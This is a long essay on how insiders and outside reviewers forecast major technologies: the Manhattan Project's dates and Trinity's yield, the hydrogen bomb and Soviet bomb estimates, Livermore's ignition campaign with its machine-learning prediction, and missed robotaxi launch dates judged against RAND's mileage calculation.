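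The forecast date for an implosion weapon then kept slipping. In May 1944 Captain William Parsons, who ran weapon engineering at Los Alamos, had told Groves in a memo now at the National Security Archive that "with good breaks" an implosion weapon of at least 1,000 tons might be possible by the end of the year. Groves later hoped for late spring 1945, and then wrote that scientific difficulties had "dissipated" that hope. In April 1945 he expected to have enough material for a test in early July. The Trinity test took place in New Mexico on 16 July.

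### How big the explosion would be

The scientists were too optimistic about dates, but nearly all of them were too pessimistic about Trinity's yield, the energy of the explosion measured in tons of TNT. In April Groves had given Stimson, the Secretary of War, a range of 4,000 to 6,000 tons for the implosion bomb. According to a passage of Groves's memoir reproduced on the blog Isegoria, the planners who chose the detonation height used 700 to 5,000 tons for that bomb and 5,000 to 15,000 for the uranium bomb.

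Senior scientists also bet a dollar each on the yield of the Trinity test. Science Musings' *In the New Mexico desert, the test was of physics itself* retells the story from the historian Richard Rhodes's book *The Making of the Atomic Bomb*. The official yield was 18,600 tons in 1945, and the government revised it to 21,000 in 1963. Hutterer (2022), in *Revising Trinity*, reports that a Los Alamos team has since estimated the yield at 24,800 tons, give or take 2,000, by measuring the remains of the explosion in melted desert sand. The errors below use the 21,000-ton figure.

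| Forecaster | Forecast (tons of TNT) | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Edward Teller | 45,000 | 2.1 times too high |
| Isidor Rabi | 18,000 | 1.2 times too low |
| Hans Bethe | 8,000 | 2.6 times too low |
| Planners' range | 700 to 5,000 | 4 to 30 times too low |
| George Kistiakowsky | about 1,000 | 21 times too low |
| Robert Oppenheimer | 300 | 70 times too low |

According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, Rabi won the pool after arriving late and taking the last number left, so the best forecast was one that no earlier player had chosen. Among the others who guessed too low, Bethe, who led the division that did the calculations, came closest. Oppenheimer, who directed the laboratory, did worst. A one-dollar bet is weak evidence of what a player believed, though, and players had some reason to pick numbers far from everyone else's.

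Kistiakowsky, the chemist in charge of the explosives, recalls in the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *Enormous Uncertainties* that he had "absolutely no confidence" in the physicists' calculations of the yield. But he bet Oppenheimer six or seven hundred dollars against ten that his own explosives would work. The physicists trusted their yield calculations and doubted the explosives. Both sides had private information and trusted the part of the bomb they had worked on, and both parts worked.

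After the test, Groves wrote to Stimson that it had been successful "beyond the most optimistic expectations of anyone" (Office of the Historian, *The Test*, 1945), but Teller had expected more than twice the actual yield. Groves also raised his forecast for the untested uranium bomb. By 24 July he expected it to yield more than 10,000 tons and perhaps as much as 30,000 (Groves, *Plan of Operations*, 1945). The bomb yielded about 15,000 tons at Hiroshima, at the top of the old range and well inside the new one.

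### The hydrogen bomb

A hydrogen bomb gets much of its energy by fusing deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen, and uses an atomic (fission) bomb to start the reaction. Scientists were optimistic about the hydrogen bomb before they had an atomic bomb. *In Any Light* (Galison and Bernstein, 1989) reports Bethe's later recollection that in 1942 he and his colleagues expected the atomic bomb to be so simple that they could put their main effort into the hydrogen bomb.

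Teller's idea, which he called the Super, was to heat one end of a mass of liquid deuterium with a fission bomb so that the burning would spread through the rest. For this to work, the fusion reactions had to heat the neighbouring fuel faster than the fuel lost energy as radiation. Early in 1944 physicists at Los Alamos became worried that the fuel would lose too much energy this way. Adding tritium, which fuses at a lower temperature, would help, but tritium had to be made in reactors that could otherwise make plutonium.

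In October 1944 Teller told Washington that the Super would probably be feasible "a relatively short time" after the first fission bomb, with about 100 scientists and technicians working on it. In October 1945 he argued that the United States could build one in five years. It took seven, a slip factor of 1.4, although very few people worked on it for much of that time. Norris Bradbury, the new director of Los Alamos, was less optimistic and had told his staff that same month that a Super "couldn't happen in our time in any event".

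In April 1946 Teller and others held a conference at Los Alamos to assess the Super, a design for a hydrogen bomb. They concluded that it could probably be built and would work, and that simple changes would fix any component that failed. Oppenheimer, Bethe and Fermi stayed away. The physicist Philip Morrison had begged critics to come because he feared that enthusiasts would dominate the meeting, but only some did. A year later Fermi said that the project needed a theorist as able as Teller but with "a high degree of pessimism".

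After the Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in 1949, the U.S. government had to decide whether to speed up work on the hydrogen bomb. Its scientific advisers, chaired by Oppenheimer, opposed doing so, largely on moral grounds. The General Advisory Committee (1949) nevertheless thought that "an imaginative and concerted attack" had a better than even chance of producing the weapon within five years. The forecast deserves some extra weight because it worked against the committee's own recommendation. A few days later, the commissioners who ran the atomic programme gave President Truman much the same forecast in the U.S. Atomic Energy Commission's *Development of a "Super" Bomb* (1949), adding that the work would probably take at least three years.

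Both bodies knew that only a full test could settle whether a design would work, and they were relying on calculations that nobody had done properly. The committee thought that each Super might need several hundred grams of tritium, a figure that stayed secret for decades. Wellerstein's *The unredacted General Advisory Committee report on the hydrogen bomb* (2026) fills in the figure from the researcher Chuck Hansen's work and notes that estimates later rose to at least 3 to 5 kilograms. Wellerstein calculates that making 5 kilograms would have taken up reactor capacity that could have produced plutonium for about 160 fission bombs, when the whole American stockpile was about 169.

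Truman ordered work on the hydrogen bomb to go ahead in January 1950. According to Bethe's *Memorandum on the History of Thermonuclear Program* (1952), Stanislaw Ulam, a mathematician working with one assistant, then recalculated the tritium requirement and got a figure so large that the bomb hardly seemed worth building. Other theorists at the laboratory confirmed the result. That summer Ulam and Fermi found that pure deuterium would probably not keep burning anyway. About six months of calculation had overturned the confidence Teller had held for six years. Bethe concluded that every important point of the 1946 programme had been wrong.

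A new idea rescued the forecast. Around the turn of 1951, Ulam was trying to make fission bombs use less material, and he proposed using the energy of one bomb to compress a second piece. Teller realised that compression would also solve the fusion problem. At a given temperature, a smaller volume holds less radiation energy, so compressed fuel puts less of its energy into radiation and more into heating itself. He also saw that radiation from the fission bomb could compress the fuel. The American Nuclear Society's *The spark of the Super* (2026) dates Ulam's two-stage proposal to February 1951. Historians still argue about how to divide the credit.

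On 1 November 1952 the United States tested the idea in the Pacific with a device called Mike, which yielded about ten megatons, equivalent to ten million tons of TNT. If that test counts as the weapon, the advisory committee's slip factor is 0.6. But Mike weighed about 80 tons, too heavy for any aircraft to carry. The first test of a bomb light enough to carry came in March 1954, still within the committee's five years.

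The committee had forecast that a group of very good physicists with plenty of money would find some way to build a hydrogen bomb. That was easier to get right, and less a matter of luck, than a forecast about one design, just as an industry roadmap is easier to get right than one company's schedule. Teller had forecast that a particular design would work, and it did not. Bethe thought that the invention was "largely accidental", and that the 1950 calculations would have led nearly any scientist but Teller to give up. Teller's optimism biased his own forecast, but it also kept him looking, which did a great deal to make the committee's forecast come true.

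Once it had a sound design for the hydrogen bomb, Los Alamos forecast well. In September 1951 the laboratory proposed a test in November 1952, while Teller wanted one four to six months earlier. In March 1952 the designers hit an unexpected problem that required a major redesign. Bethe reports that the redesign barely fit the November date and that a test on Teller's schedule would very probably have failed. Bethe had sided with the laboratory, but the redesign did happen.

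Forecasting the yield remained harder than forecasting the date. The Castle Bravo bomb, tested in March 1954, was expected to yield about 6 megatons and yielded 15. Its fuel contained lithium, and the designers knew that the rare isotope, lithium-6, would produce tritium when hit by neutrons. They had treated lithium-7, which made up about 60 percent of the lithium, as inert. But the very fast neutrons in the explosion broke up lithium-7 too, releasing extra tritium and neutrons. The wind carried fallout onto inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the boat's crew died.

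Bravo's designers could not have learned from the Mike test how lithium would behave, because Mike's fuel was liquid deuterium and contained no lithium. A few weeks after Bravo, another bomb in the same series yielded about a tenth of the expected one megaton.

### Forecasts of the Soviet bomb

American officials also had to forecast the progress of foreign programmes they could not observe. In December 1942 Bush's committee thought that Germany might be six months or a year ahead, but admitted that comparisons were "nearly pure speculation". Germany never got a reactor to sustain a chain reaction. After the war officials underestimated how quickly the Soviet Union would build an atomic bomb, which it first tested on 29 August 1949.

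Groves had thought the Soviets might need as long as 20 years. He had spent the war trying to buy up the world's uranium ore and knew well how much industry a bomb required. A study for the Air Materiel Command, from about 1947, judged the Soviets unlikely to have atomic weapons in quantity for 8 to 15 years. Los Alamos had planned on a Soviet bomb in 1952. In July 1948 the CIA gave mid-1953 as the most probable date and mid-1950 as the earliest possible. The Soviets tested a bomb 14 months later, most of a year before the CIA's earliest date. The slip factor for the probable date is about 0.2.

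Many physicists did better, predicting that the Soviets would take about five years from Hiroshima to build a bomb, when they actually took four. The physicists reasoned more from a base rate than from intelligence. The Americans had needed about three years from the decision to build, and the Soviets would start out knowing that a bomb was possible. The MAUD Committee had remarked in 1941 that its methods would probably suggest themselves "to any capable physicist", but Groves did not assume this of Soviet engineers.

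His private information was mostly about how hard the job had been for Americans, and the Soviets held the secrets that might have improved his forecast. He did not know that they had spies at Los Alamos, including the physicist Klaus Fuchs, who had given them a detailed description of the implosion bomb, or how much ore they would find in Central Asia and eastern Europe.

Insiders' forecasts about the Soviet hydrogen bomb also erred in both directions. In October 1949 Ernest Lawrence and Luis Alvarez, two Berkeley physicists, warned Congress that the Soviets might already be ahead. Most of the advisory committee thought it by no means certain that the Soviets would have a hydrogen bomb within a decade. Bethe, who knew the American design and the chance events that led to it, wrote in 1952 that it would be "a most remarkable coincidence" if the Soviets had taken a similar course. The Soviets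 tested a bomb that used the same principle in November 1955, three years after the American Mike test.

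## Fusion ignition at Livermore and simulations used beyond their tests

Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, which Teller helped to found in 1952, has spent half a century trying to burn fusion fuel with a laser instead of an atomic bomb. Its National Ignition Facility (NIF), finished in 2009, fires 192 beams into a small gold cylinder called a hohlraum. The heated walls give off X-rays, which blast away the surface of a peppercorn-sized capsule in the middle. The recoil drives the rest of the capsule inward and squeezes the deuterium and tritium fuel. If the implosion is fast and round enough, the centre passes 100 million degrees and the fuel starts to fuse. The reactions make helium nuclei, which heat the fuel around them and spread the burn.

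Livermore counted a shot as ignition if fusion released at least as much energy as the laser delivered to the target, according to GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* (2010). A shot can meet that standard and still fall far short of what a power station needs, since the laser draws over 300 megajoules from the grid to deliver about 2. But Livermore's National Ignition Facility (NIF) is already running, and researchers can test a forecast there within a day, while ITER, the huge magnetic fusion reactor in France, is still under construction.

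### Forecasting from smaller lasers

Livermore's designers could not test an ignition capsule before NIF was built, because no existing laser was powerful enough. They relied on computer codes that simulate the X-rays, the capsule and the fuel, which they checked against experiments on smaller lasers. Nova, Livermore's largest laser before NIF, delivered 120 kilojoules (kJ), one-fifteenth of NIF's design energy of 1.8 MJ.

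Gaffney, Humbird and colleagues (2023) describe in *Data-driven Prediction of Scaling and Ignition of Inertial Confinement Fusion Experiments* how designers adjust a range of tuning parameters in such codes until the simulations match past shots, then run the tuned code on a new design. But several combinations of settings can match the past shots equally well and still give different predictions for a much bigger one.

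The designers grew more confident in their designs even though they had no bigger laser to test them on. In 2005 the National Ignition Campaign, the programme set up to reach ignition, presented slides comparing a new design with one from 1997. According to the slides, better hohlraum materials and a beryllium capsule would raise the share of laser energy reaching the capsule from 9.7 to 16.5 percent, so a 1 MJ shot would have about the same safety margin as the old design at 1.7 MJ. The arithmetic is right, since the capsule would get about 0.165 MJ either way. The designers planned to use the improvement to start at 1 MJ rather than keep it as extra margin, partly because NIF's glass could not yet survive many shots at full energy.

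The Energy Department first aimed for ignition in 2010. The ignition campaign's June 2005 plan ran to the end of September 2011, and an August 2008 revision extended it to September 2012 and raised the cost from $1.6 billion to over $2 billion. NIF first ignited a capsule in December 2022, so the slip factor is 2.8 for the 2005 plan and 3.5 for the 2008 revision. Orion's later forecast also had the larger slip factor.

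Those dates were targets. *Review of the National Ignition Campaign 2009-2012* (Lindl et al., 2014) describes the goal as showing ignition by then "if possible". But the designers did make a forecast about the physics when they told GAO in 2010 that 1.2 to 1.3 MJ should be enough for ignition, even after losses.

### What the outside reviewers saw

In 2005 Congress asked JASON, a group of mostly academic scientists who advise the US government, to review the plan. Its members spent several months going through Livermore's calculations with the people who had made them. Hammer, Bildsten and colleagues (2005) concluded in *NIF Ignition* that success in 2010, "while possible, is unlikely". They pointed out that the expected performance came from simulation, and that small unfavorable changes in a few calculated numbers would prevent ignition at 1 MJ.

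They also noted that experiments at the Nevada Test Site, where the United States tested nuclear weapons, had reportedly established that fusion capsules could work in principle. They thought the open question was whether a 1.8 MJ laser could make them work. The risks they named were interference between the laser light and the plasma (hot ionized gas) in the hohlraum, lopsided implosions, and instabilities in the capsule, all of which turned out to matter.

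JASON repeated its warning in 2009. GAO added in 2010 that Livermore had not yet tested capsule instabilities at NIF under ignition-like conditions, and that experiments on other lasers had reached only lower speeds and pressures. JASON had asked for a standing committee of outside experts, but Livermore took four years to form one and had it report to the laboratory's director. GAO doubted that the committee's members could be fully candid.

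JASON's reviewers had most of the insiders' data but no stake in the schedule, and they forecast better. The warning signs were already in Livermore's own data, so part of its error was probably optimism. But the reviewers were also too optimistic in expecting the target technology and most of the measuring instruments to be ready by 2010. Lindl and colleagues report that in 2009 NIF lacked almost all the instruments and infrastructure it needed, and that installing them took about half of the three-year campaign.

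### Why the capsules fell short

The campaign ended on 30 September 2012 without ignition. The laser had exceeded its design specifications, according to Laser Focus World's *Will NIF number nuclear fusion among its accomplishments?*. Engineers could test the laser piece by piece, and they forecast its performance well. According to Nuclear News (2013), the Energy Department's final review found that the capsules had reached about one-tenth of ignition conditions. The reviewers saw too many uncertainties to say whether the approach would ever work.

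The shortfall built up in stages. Plasma in the hohlraum scattered some of the laser light and shifted some between beams, so the X-rays were weaker and less even than planned. The uneven X-rays squeezed the capsule into a lopsided shape, so less of its motion became pressure. Small flaws on the capsule grew as it shrank, and fingers of cold material pushed into the hot centre and cooled it. The pressure at the centre reached only a third to a half of what was needed, and the fuel never got hot enough to heat itself.

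One shot from March 2012 shows the size of each effect. *Machine Learning Enabled Quantitative Prediction of the First-Ever Igniting Inertial Confinement Fusion* (slides by Kustowski, Gaffney and colleagues, 2023) includes a reconstruction of the shot that other Livermore physicists published in 2016. Those physicists simulated a perfect implosion and then added the known flaws. The "tent" is a very thin membrane that holds the capsule in place.

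| Version of the shot | Neutrons produced | Times below a perfect implosion |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation, perfectly round | 3.3 × 10¹⁶ | 1 |
| Simulation, rough surface only | about 7 × 10¹⁵ | 5 |
| Simulation, uneven X-rays only | 3.9 × 10¹⁵ | 8 |
| Simulation, tent only | 2.2 × 10¹⁵ | 15 |
| Simulation, all flaws, two dimensions | 1.1 × 10¹⁵ | 30 |
| Simulation, all flaws, three dimensions | 6.0 × 10¹⁴ | about 50 |
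| Measured | 4.2 × 10¹⁴ | about 80 |

Each neutron accounts for 17.6 million electronvolts of fusion energy, so the measured yield was about 1.2 kJ. Even the perfectly round version yields about 93 kJ, less than a tenth of what ignition required, so flaws in the capsule can't have been the only problem.

The full simulation came within a factor of 1.4 of the measurement, so the codes contained much of the right physics. But the physicists ran it years later, when they knew the measured result and which flaws to include. In 2010 nobody knew how large the flaws would be, and only shots on NIF could measure them.

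Small errors mattered so much because fusion yield is extremely sensitive to the capsule's implosion speed. Hsu, Cheng and Bradley, in *Analysis of NIF scaling using physics informed machine learning*, found that in shots mostly before 2016 the yield rose with roughly the sixteenth power of the speed. On that fit, an implosion 5 percent too slow loses more than half its yield. They counted over 120 frozen-fuel shots in eight years. None ignited, and yields were well below what the designers expected.

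Designers probably made the forecast worse by using the same codes to choose the target and then to predict its performance. If a code's errors vary from design to design, the design that looks best will often be one whose performance the code overestimates.

### From 17 kilojoules to ignition

After 2012 Livermore looked for designs that could tolerate flaws, even if a perfect version would have yielded less. Designers reshaped the laser pulse to keep the capsule more stable. Livermore's 2013 talk *NIF* reported 17 kJ of fusion energy from 1,900 kJ of laser light. Designers also cut the gas in the hohlraum, which reduced scattering and made the hohlraum easier to model. By October 2014 diamond capsules had given over three times the yield of the 2012 plastic ones, according to Rosen (2014). In 2017 the record yield was about 54 kJ.

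By then many people doubted that NIF would ever achieve ignition. A May 2016 government report, quoted by the American Institute of Physics (AIP), said "The question is if the NIF will be able to reach ignition" with its existing setup, "and not when". Stephen Bodner, who had run a competing laser fusion programme at the Naval Research Laboratory, told Physics Today that the report confirmed what he had predicted in 1995.

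Bodner was right about the designs of the time but too pessimistic about the laser, much as the lithography experts had mistaken the limits of their current machines for the limits of the technology. NIF later ignited a capsule with 1.9 MJ, so the old claim that about 1.8 MJ would be enough was nearly right, although ignition required designs that nobody had in 2010.

On 8 August 2021 a shot with 1.9 MJ of laser light yielded 1.35 MJ. R&D World reported that this was 8 times the yields from that spring and 25 times the old record. Yields jump like this near ignition because a slightly better implosion lets the fuel heat itself, which causes more fusion.

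Livermore then repeated the shot several times, and none of the repeats matched it. Small differences between capsules, or in how the laser fired, changed the yield a great deal. The repeats were disappointing but very useful for forecasting, because they showed how much the results varied. A record is likely to be partly luck, so a forecaster who had only the August shot would have expected too much from the next one.

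### The forecast made before the December 2022 shot

A group at Livermore used the repeats to forecast a new design. Kustowski and colleagues explain the method, which has four steps:

1. For each past shot, work out which hidden flaws, such as lopsidedness, mixing or bad timing, would make a simulation match the measurements. This takes about a million trial runs, far too many for the full code, so the group trained a neural network on about 30,000 simulations to imitate it.
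2. Combine the shots into one distribution showing how large the flaws usually are and how they vary together.
3. Run a few dozen simulations of the new design and use them to adjust the network to it.
4. Draw flaws at random from the distribution, put them into the new design and count how often it ignites.

In Kahneman and Tversky's terms, the simulations supply the details of the case and the past shots supply the base rate.

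Livermore made only small changes to the old design, raising the laser energy 8 percent, from 1.9 to 2.05 MJ, and making the capsule slightly thicker. According to FedScoop's *Machine-learning models predicted ignition in fusion breakthrough experiment*, the designers chose these changes by their usual methods and used machine learning only for the prediction. They are therefore less likely to have picked a design because the forecasting model happened to overrate it.

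The group finished its prediction in late November and showed it to the laboratory's leaders a few days before the shot. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *High-performance computing, AI and cognitive simulation helped LLNL conquer fusion ignition* gives the predicted chance of ignition as 50.2 percent, compared with 17.3 percent for the August 2021 design. The shot, on 5 December 2022, produced 3.15 MJ of fusion energy from 2.05 MJ of laser light.

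Other accounts give different numbers.

| Account | December 2022 design | August 2021 design |
|---|---|---|
| Livermore's article on the forecast | 50.2% | 17.3% |
| Kustowski and colleagues, November 2023 | 48% | 7% |
| Paper in *Science*, August 2025 | 74% | 0.5% |

Before the shot, the forecast was about 50 percent. The laboratory's director, Kim Budil, said at the press conference on 13 December 2022 that the pre-shot predictions had given a "better than 50% chance". An abstract for a talk at Imperial College London puts the forecast a week before the experiment at around 50 percent. The higher figure in the *Science* paper, which used about 150,000 simulations, came later. Kelli Humbird, a co-author, told Gizmodo's *Scientists Taught AI to Predict Nuclear Fusion Success* that changes to the model's physics after the shot had raised the figure from 50 to 70 percent.

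The changes may well have improved the model, but the group made them knowing which design had ignited. Between the first version and the last, the probability rose for the successful design and fell for the unsuccessful one. The Brier score for December 2022 is about 0.50 at the original probability and 0.14 at 74 percent. Only the original probability counts as a forecast, and it scored the same as a coin toss.

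That score understates how good the forecast was. NIF had never ignited a capsule, so an outsider using the base rate might have given ignition a 5 percent chance, which scores 1.8. The group also forecast the whole range of possible yields, and Brian Spears, one of its leaders, recalled that the result fell towards the upper end of the range meant to hold half of all outcomes. The Livermore article also gives a projected yield of two to three times the 2021 record. This can't have been the median forecast, because a 50 percent chance of beating 2.05 MJ puts the median at about 1.5 times the record.

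### Later shots

The next ignition came on 30 July 2023. Poland's plasma physics institute, IFPiLM, lists it and later ones, some of which are in this table.

| Date | Laser energy (MJ) | Fusion energy (MJ) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2021 | 1.9 | 1.35 | 0.7 |
| December 2022 | 2.05 | 3.15 | 1.5 |
| July 2023 | 2.05 | 3.88 | 1.9 |
| February 2024 | 2.2 | 5.2 | 2.4 |
| February 2025 | 2.05 | 5.0 | 2.4 |
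| April 2025 | 2.08 | 8.6 | 4.1 |

In a November 2023 talk, Kustowski and colleagues compared further shots of the 2.05 MJ design with their forecast and said that the shots had validated it. The talk's abstract makes the weaker and better-supported claim that later experiments "begin to form a validation set". A handful of shots cannot show that 48 percent was right rather than 35 or 60, and the group was evaluating its own model.

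The same talk gave odds for three designs that NIF had not yet tried. It gave them 83, 93 and 74 percent chances of ignition, and even odds of yielding 2.8 to 7.3 MJ, 6.0 to 9.9 MJ and 1.9 to 8.6 MJ, respectively. The three ignitions that IFPiLM lists from February 2024 to February 2025 yielded 4.1 to 5.2 MJ, which is within the first and third ranges but below the second, the most optimistic. This is a loose check, because the list omits failed shots and NIF may have fired other designs.

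Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (2026) still listed 8.6 MJ as the record in March 2026. A month earlier, NIF's director reported that damage to the laser's optics was increasing and had forced a temporary limit on its energy (Brunton (2026), in *National Ignition Facility Update*). In 2005, JASON had listed optics damage among the risks.

Livermore is also preparing an upgrade to about 2.6 MJ, roughly a fifth more than any shot in the table. Kustowski and colleagues used 30,000 simulations to study that range and found that yields may level off after the upgrade. This forecast extrapolates much less than the jump from Nova did, and the group can now tune its codes on shots that ignited. But it extrapolates further than the 8 percent step of 2022, and no shot has yet tested capsules at that energy.

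## Robotaxi predictions and the rare events that fleet data missed

Livermore's forecasters used a handful of repeated shots to learn how much their results varied. The companies developing robotaxis, or driverless taxis, had far more data. By 2019 their test cars had driven millions of miles on public roads, but the companies still missed nearly every date they predicted. Almost all of those miles were ordinary driving, while the dates depended on how the cars would handle situations that come up once in a hundred thousand miles, or once in a hundred million.

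### Seven dated predictions

Around 2016, nearly every large carmaker and technology company predicted widespread self-driving cars by 2020, according to Scientific American's *‘Self-Driving’ Cars Begin to Emerge from a Cloud of Hype*. The table lists seven predictions that insiders made between 2015 and 2019.

| When | Who | Prediction | Outcome | Slip factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Chris Urmson, Google | His 11-year-old son would never need a driving licence | When the boy reached 16, driverless taxis served a few suburbs of Phoenix | none |
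| 2016 | Ford | Robotaxis without steering wheels, in high volume, in 2021 | Argo AI, which Ford funded to develop the technology, closed in 2022 | none |
| 2016 | John Zimmer, Lyft | Most Lyft rides in self-driving cars by 2021 | Lyft sold its self-driving unit in 2021 | none |
| 2016 | Uber | 13,000 self-driving taxis by 2019 | About 250 test vehicles | none |
| November 2017 | General Motors, owner of Cruise | Driverless rides at scale in dense cities in 2019 | First paid rides in June 2022, but never at scale | 2.2 |
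| March 2018 | Waymo, formerly Google's project | Up to 20,000 Jaguars in the first two years of production | About 4,000 vehicles of all makes in October 2026 | at least 1.8 |
| April 2019 | Elon Musk, Tesla | A car with no steering wheel or pedals in about two years | First passengers in September 2026 | 3.7 |

Ford, Lyft and Uber gave up their robotaxi programs, so they have no slip factor, and an average over the other rows would make the industry's forecasts look more accurate than they were. Lyft's John Zimmer later became more pessimistic, saying in 2022 that the technology would not replace drivers for at least a decade, according to The Conversation.

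Some of the seven were not strictly forecasts. According to a 2024 article on techyes, Urmson, who led Google's project, was describing a goal. The article adds that his son was 20 by then. Musk did make a forecast, which The Dispatch quotes as "probably two years from now". At the same event he said Tesla would have over a million robotaxis on the road in 2020.

Waymo's plan falls somewhere in between. Waymo's *Meet our newest self-driving vehicle* announced "up to 20,000" electric Jaguars "in the next few years", enough for about a million trips on a typical day. Jaguar Land Rover (2018) was more precise: the cars would join the driverless fleet from 2020, with up to 20,000 built in the first two years of production. Those two years would have ended by late 2022 at the latest, 57 months after the announcement. Because "up to" sets a ceiling, the companies were not strictly wrong to build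 fewer, but readers would not have taken "up to 20,000" to mean 4,000.

The announcement also implied that each car would make 50 trips a day, since 20,000 cars were to provide a million. In October 2026 Waymo had roughly 4,000 cars and was giving more than half a million paid rides a week, according to *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* (Stumpf, 2026). That is about 18 rides per car per day. At this rate, even the full 20,000 Jaguars would have made only about 360,000 trips a day.

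### What the fleets counted

Companies testing self-driving cars in California had to report to the state each year how many miles the cars had driven and the number of disengagements. A disengagement happens when the safety driver takes over from the software, or the software hands back control, because something has gone wrong. Investors and journalists ranked companies by miles per disengagement.

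| Company | 2015 | 2016 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, later Waymo | about 1,200 | about 5,100 | about 30,000 |
| Cruise | – | about 54 | about 28,500 |

Companies could easily have gotten the dates they were giving from these figures. American drivers have a police-reported crash about once every 500,000 miles. At the end of 2016 Waymo's figure was a hundredth of that, but it had quadrupled in a year. At that pace, the cars would have needed another 3.3 years, until early 2020, to reach 500,000 miles. I have no evidence that anyone at Google did this calculation, but Moore's method of extending a measured trend would have given the same date.

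Waymo's pace then slowed, and it needed four more years to improve another sixfold. Moore's trend line worked because he measured the quantity he wanted to forecast, whereas disengagements are only a proxy for crashes. Companies also chose which takeovers to report and which roads to drive on. Fortune (2017) defended Uber by noting that it drove many of its miles in central Pittsburgh, where driving is harder than on a California highway.

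By 2020 Cruise and Waymo had almost the same score. Four years later General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis, and Waymo was expanding.

### The RAND calculation

In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, asked how far a fleet would have to drive to show that it was at least as safe as human drivers. About 1.09 people die for every 100 million miles that Americans drive. If deaths happen independently at a rate of λ per mile, the chance of seeing none in n miles is e^(−λn). To have 95 percent confidence that its cars are no deadlier than human drivers, a fleet must drive so far without a death that cars with the human rate would have had only a 5 percent chance of doing the same:

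e^(−λn) = 0.05, so n = 3.0 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles.

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need twelve and a half years without a death to show, with 95 percent confidence, that they are no deadlier than human drivers. One death in that time would raise the required distance from about 275 million miles to about 435 million, and two would raise it to about 580 million. Measuring the death rate to within 20 percent would take about 96 deaths, or 8.8 billion miles at the human rate.

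The table compares 275 million miles with the distances the companies had driven. The early figures come from Fortune. *特斯拉加速切割“旧故事”，马斯克回应“FSD入华* (苏, 2026) puts Tesla's driverless total at nearly 3.2 million kilometres at the end of September 2026. TechRadar's *Tesla Cybercab finally hits the roads after two-year wait* puts Waymo's lead over Tesla that month at about 200 million miles.

| Fleet | Miles | Share of 275 million |
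|---|---|---|
| Cruise, California, 2016 | 9,776 | 0.004% |
| Waymo, California, by early 2017 | 636,000 | 0.2% |
| Uber, a year at its March 2017 pace | about 1 million | 0.4% |
| Tesla Autopilot, by early 2017 | 222 million | 81% |
| Tesla without a driver, September 2026 | about 2 million | 0.7% |
| Waymo, September 2026 | about 200 million | about 73% |

Tesla's 222 million miles should be judged separately from the others because Autopilot was a driver-assistance system, and a human was supposed to watch the road and correct its mistakes. The data from those miles included what the cars' sensors detected, but not what would have happened without a driver.

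In the years when companies were promising robotaxis by 2020, none of them could have known from its own driving record whether its cars would kill more people than human drivers do. In March 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. VentureBeat reports that a year later Uber put its total test distance at "millions" of miles. If that meant three million, human drivers would have had about a 3 percent chance of a death over the same distance. One death over that distance is a bad sign, but it isn't enough to establish the cars' death rate.

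Relying on RAND's figure of 275 million miles can make a forecast too late. Crashes and injuries are far more common than deaths, so developers can test a fleet's safety on them much sooner. The same formula requires about 1.6 million miles without a crash, or 3.9 million without an injury. Waymo started offering driverless rides to the public near Phoenix in October 2020, after roughly 20 million miles of testing on public roads. An outsider who had assumed that Waymo needed 275 million miles before launching would have forecast a date in the late 2020s.

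### Problems that nobody had met yet

Engineers fix the problems they know about, which makes a fleet's record an overly optimistic guide to its future. If a fleet has driven n miles and met f kinds of problem exactly once each, a statistical result called the Good–Turing estimate puts the chance that the next mile brings a new kind of problem at about f/n. For example, a fleet that had met 50 kinds of problem exactly once in a million miles (both numbers are invented) should expect a new kind about every 20,000 miles, even after its engineers had fixed every known problem. A company could calculate this from its own logs, but outsiders could not because they saw only the totals.

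In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and knocked her into the path of a driverless Cruise car, which hit her too. The car stopped, then tried to pull over with her trapped underneath and dragged her about 20 feet. Despite millions of miles of city driving, Cruise's software was not prepared for a person under the car. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits that month.

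In November 2026, three Waymo cars drove into a construction zone on a California freeway, and the next day another tried to get past highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic. According to ABC News' *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (2026), the state banned Waymo's driverless cars from freeways on 11 November, and the company stopped selling freeway rides in every market. Waymo said that the construction zone incidents involved no injuries or collisions. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* notes that Waymo had already halted freeway rides in the state once that year.

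The three cars in one construction zone also show a weakness in the RAND formula, which assumes that failures are independent. Unlike human drivers, cars that run the same software have the same blind spots, so a single one can cause several cars to fail on the same day.

Little in Waymo's ordinary safety figures suggested that a ban was coming. Hubbard (2026) found in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* that Waymo had 6.0 collisions per million miles in California between July and September, the lowest rate in the seven quarters for which the state has published comparable data. The regulator acted on a few unusual incidents instead.

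### Uber's internal projections

Insiders' private expectations rarely become public, but a court unsealed some of Uber's 2016 planning papers after Waymo sued the company in 2017 over trade secrets that Waymo said a former engineer had stolen. FreightWaves' *Uber planned on running 13,000 self-driving taxis by 2019* describes a presentation from early 2016 in which Uber projected that self-driving cars would be profitable by 2018. In another report, Uber projected that 13,000 of them would be on the road by 2019. It was spending $20 million a month on the technology.

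Within months Uber's forecast had grown to 75,000 self-driving taxis, though accounts differ on the year it was for. Mind Matters' *Even Uber didn't believe in Uber's self-driving taxis* quotes Jeffrey Rothfeder of Fast Company, who says that Uber raised its 2019 figure from 13,000 to over 75,000 in four months. FreightWaves, writing the week after the court released the papers, reports the 75,000 as a forecast for 13 cities in 2022. The later year seems more likely, because Rothfeder also mentions a plan for tens of thousands of Uber taxis in 13 cities in 2022. If so, Uber was extending its forecast to a later year rather than multiplying its 2019 figure by almost six, which makes the increase a little less unreasonable.

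According to Rothfeder, nobody at Uber had vetted the figures, and Eric Meyhofer, the head of the self-driving unit, called them "hypothetical scenarios". Meyhofer's description should also be discounted somewhat, because Uber had a strong incentive to make its own projections look worthless. Waymo was claiming $1.85 billion in damages, while Uber's expert witness estimated them at $605,000. Still, if nobody had worked out a better number, the projections were not strategic misrepresentation, which requires somebody to know that the figure is too favourable.

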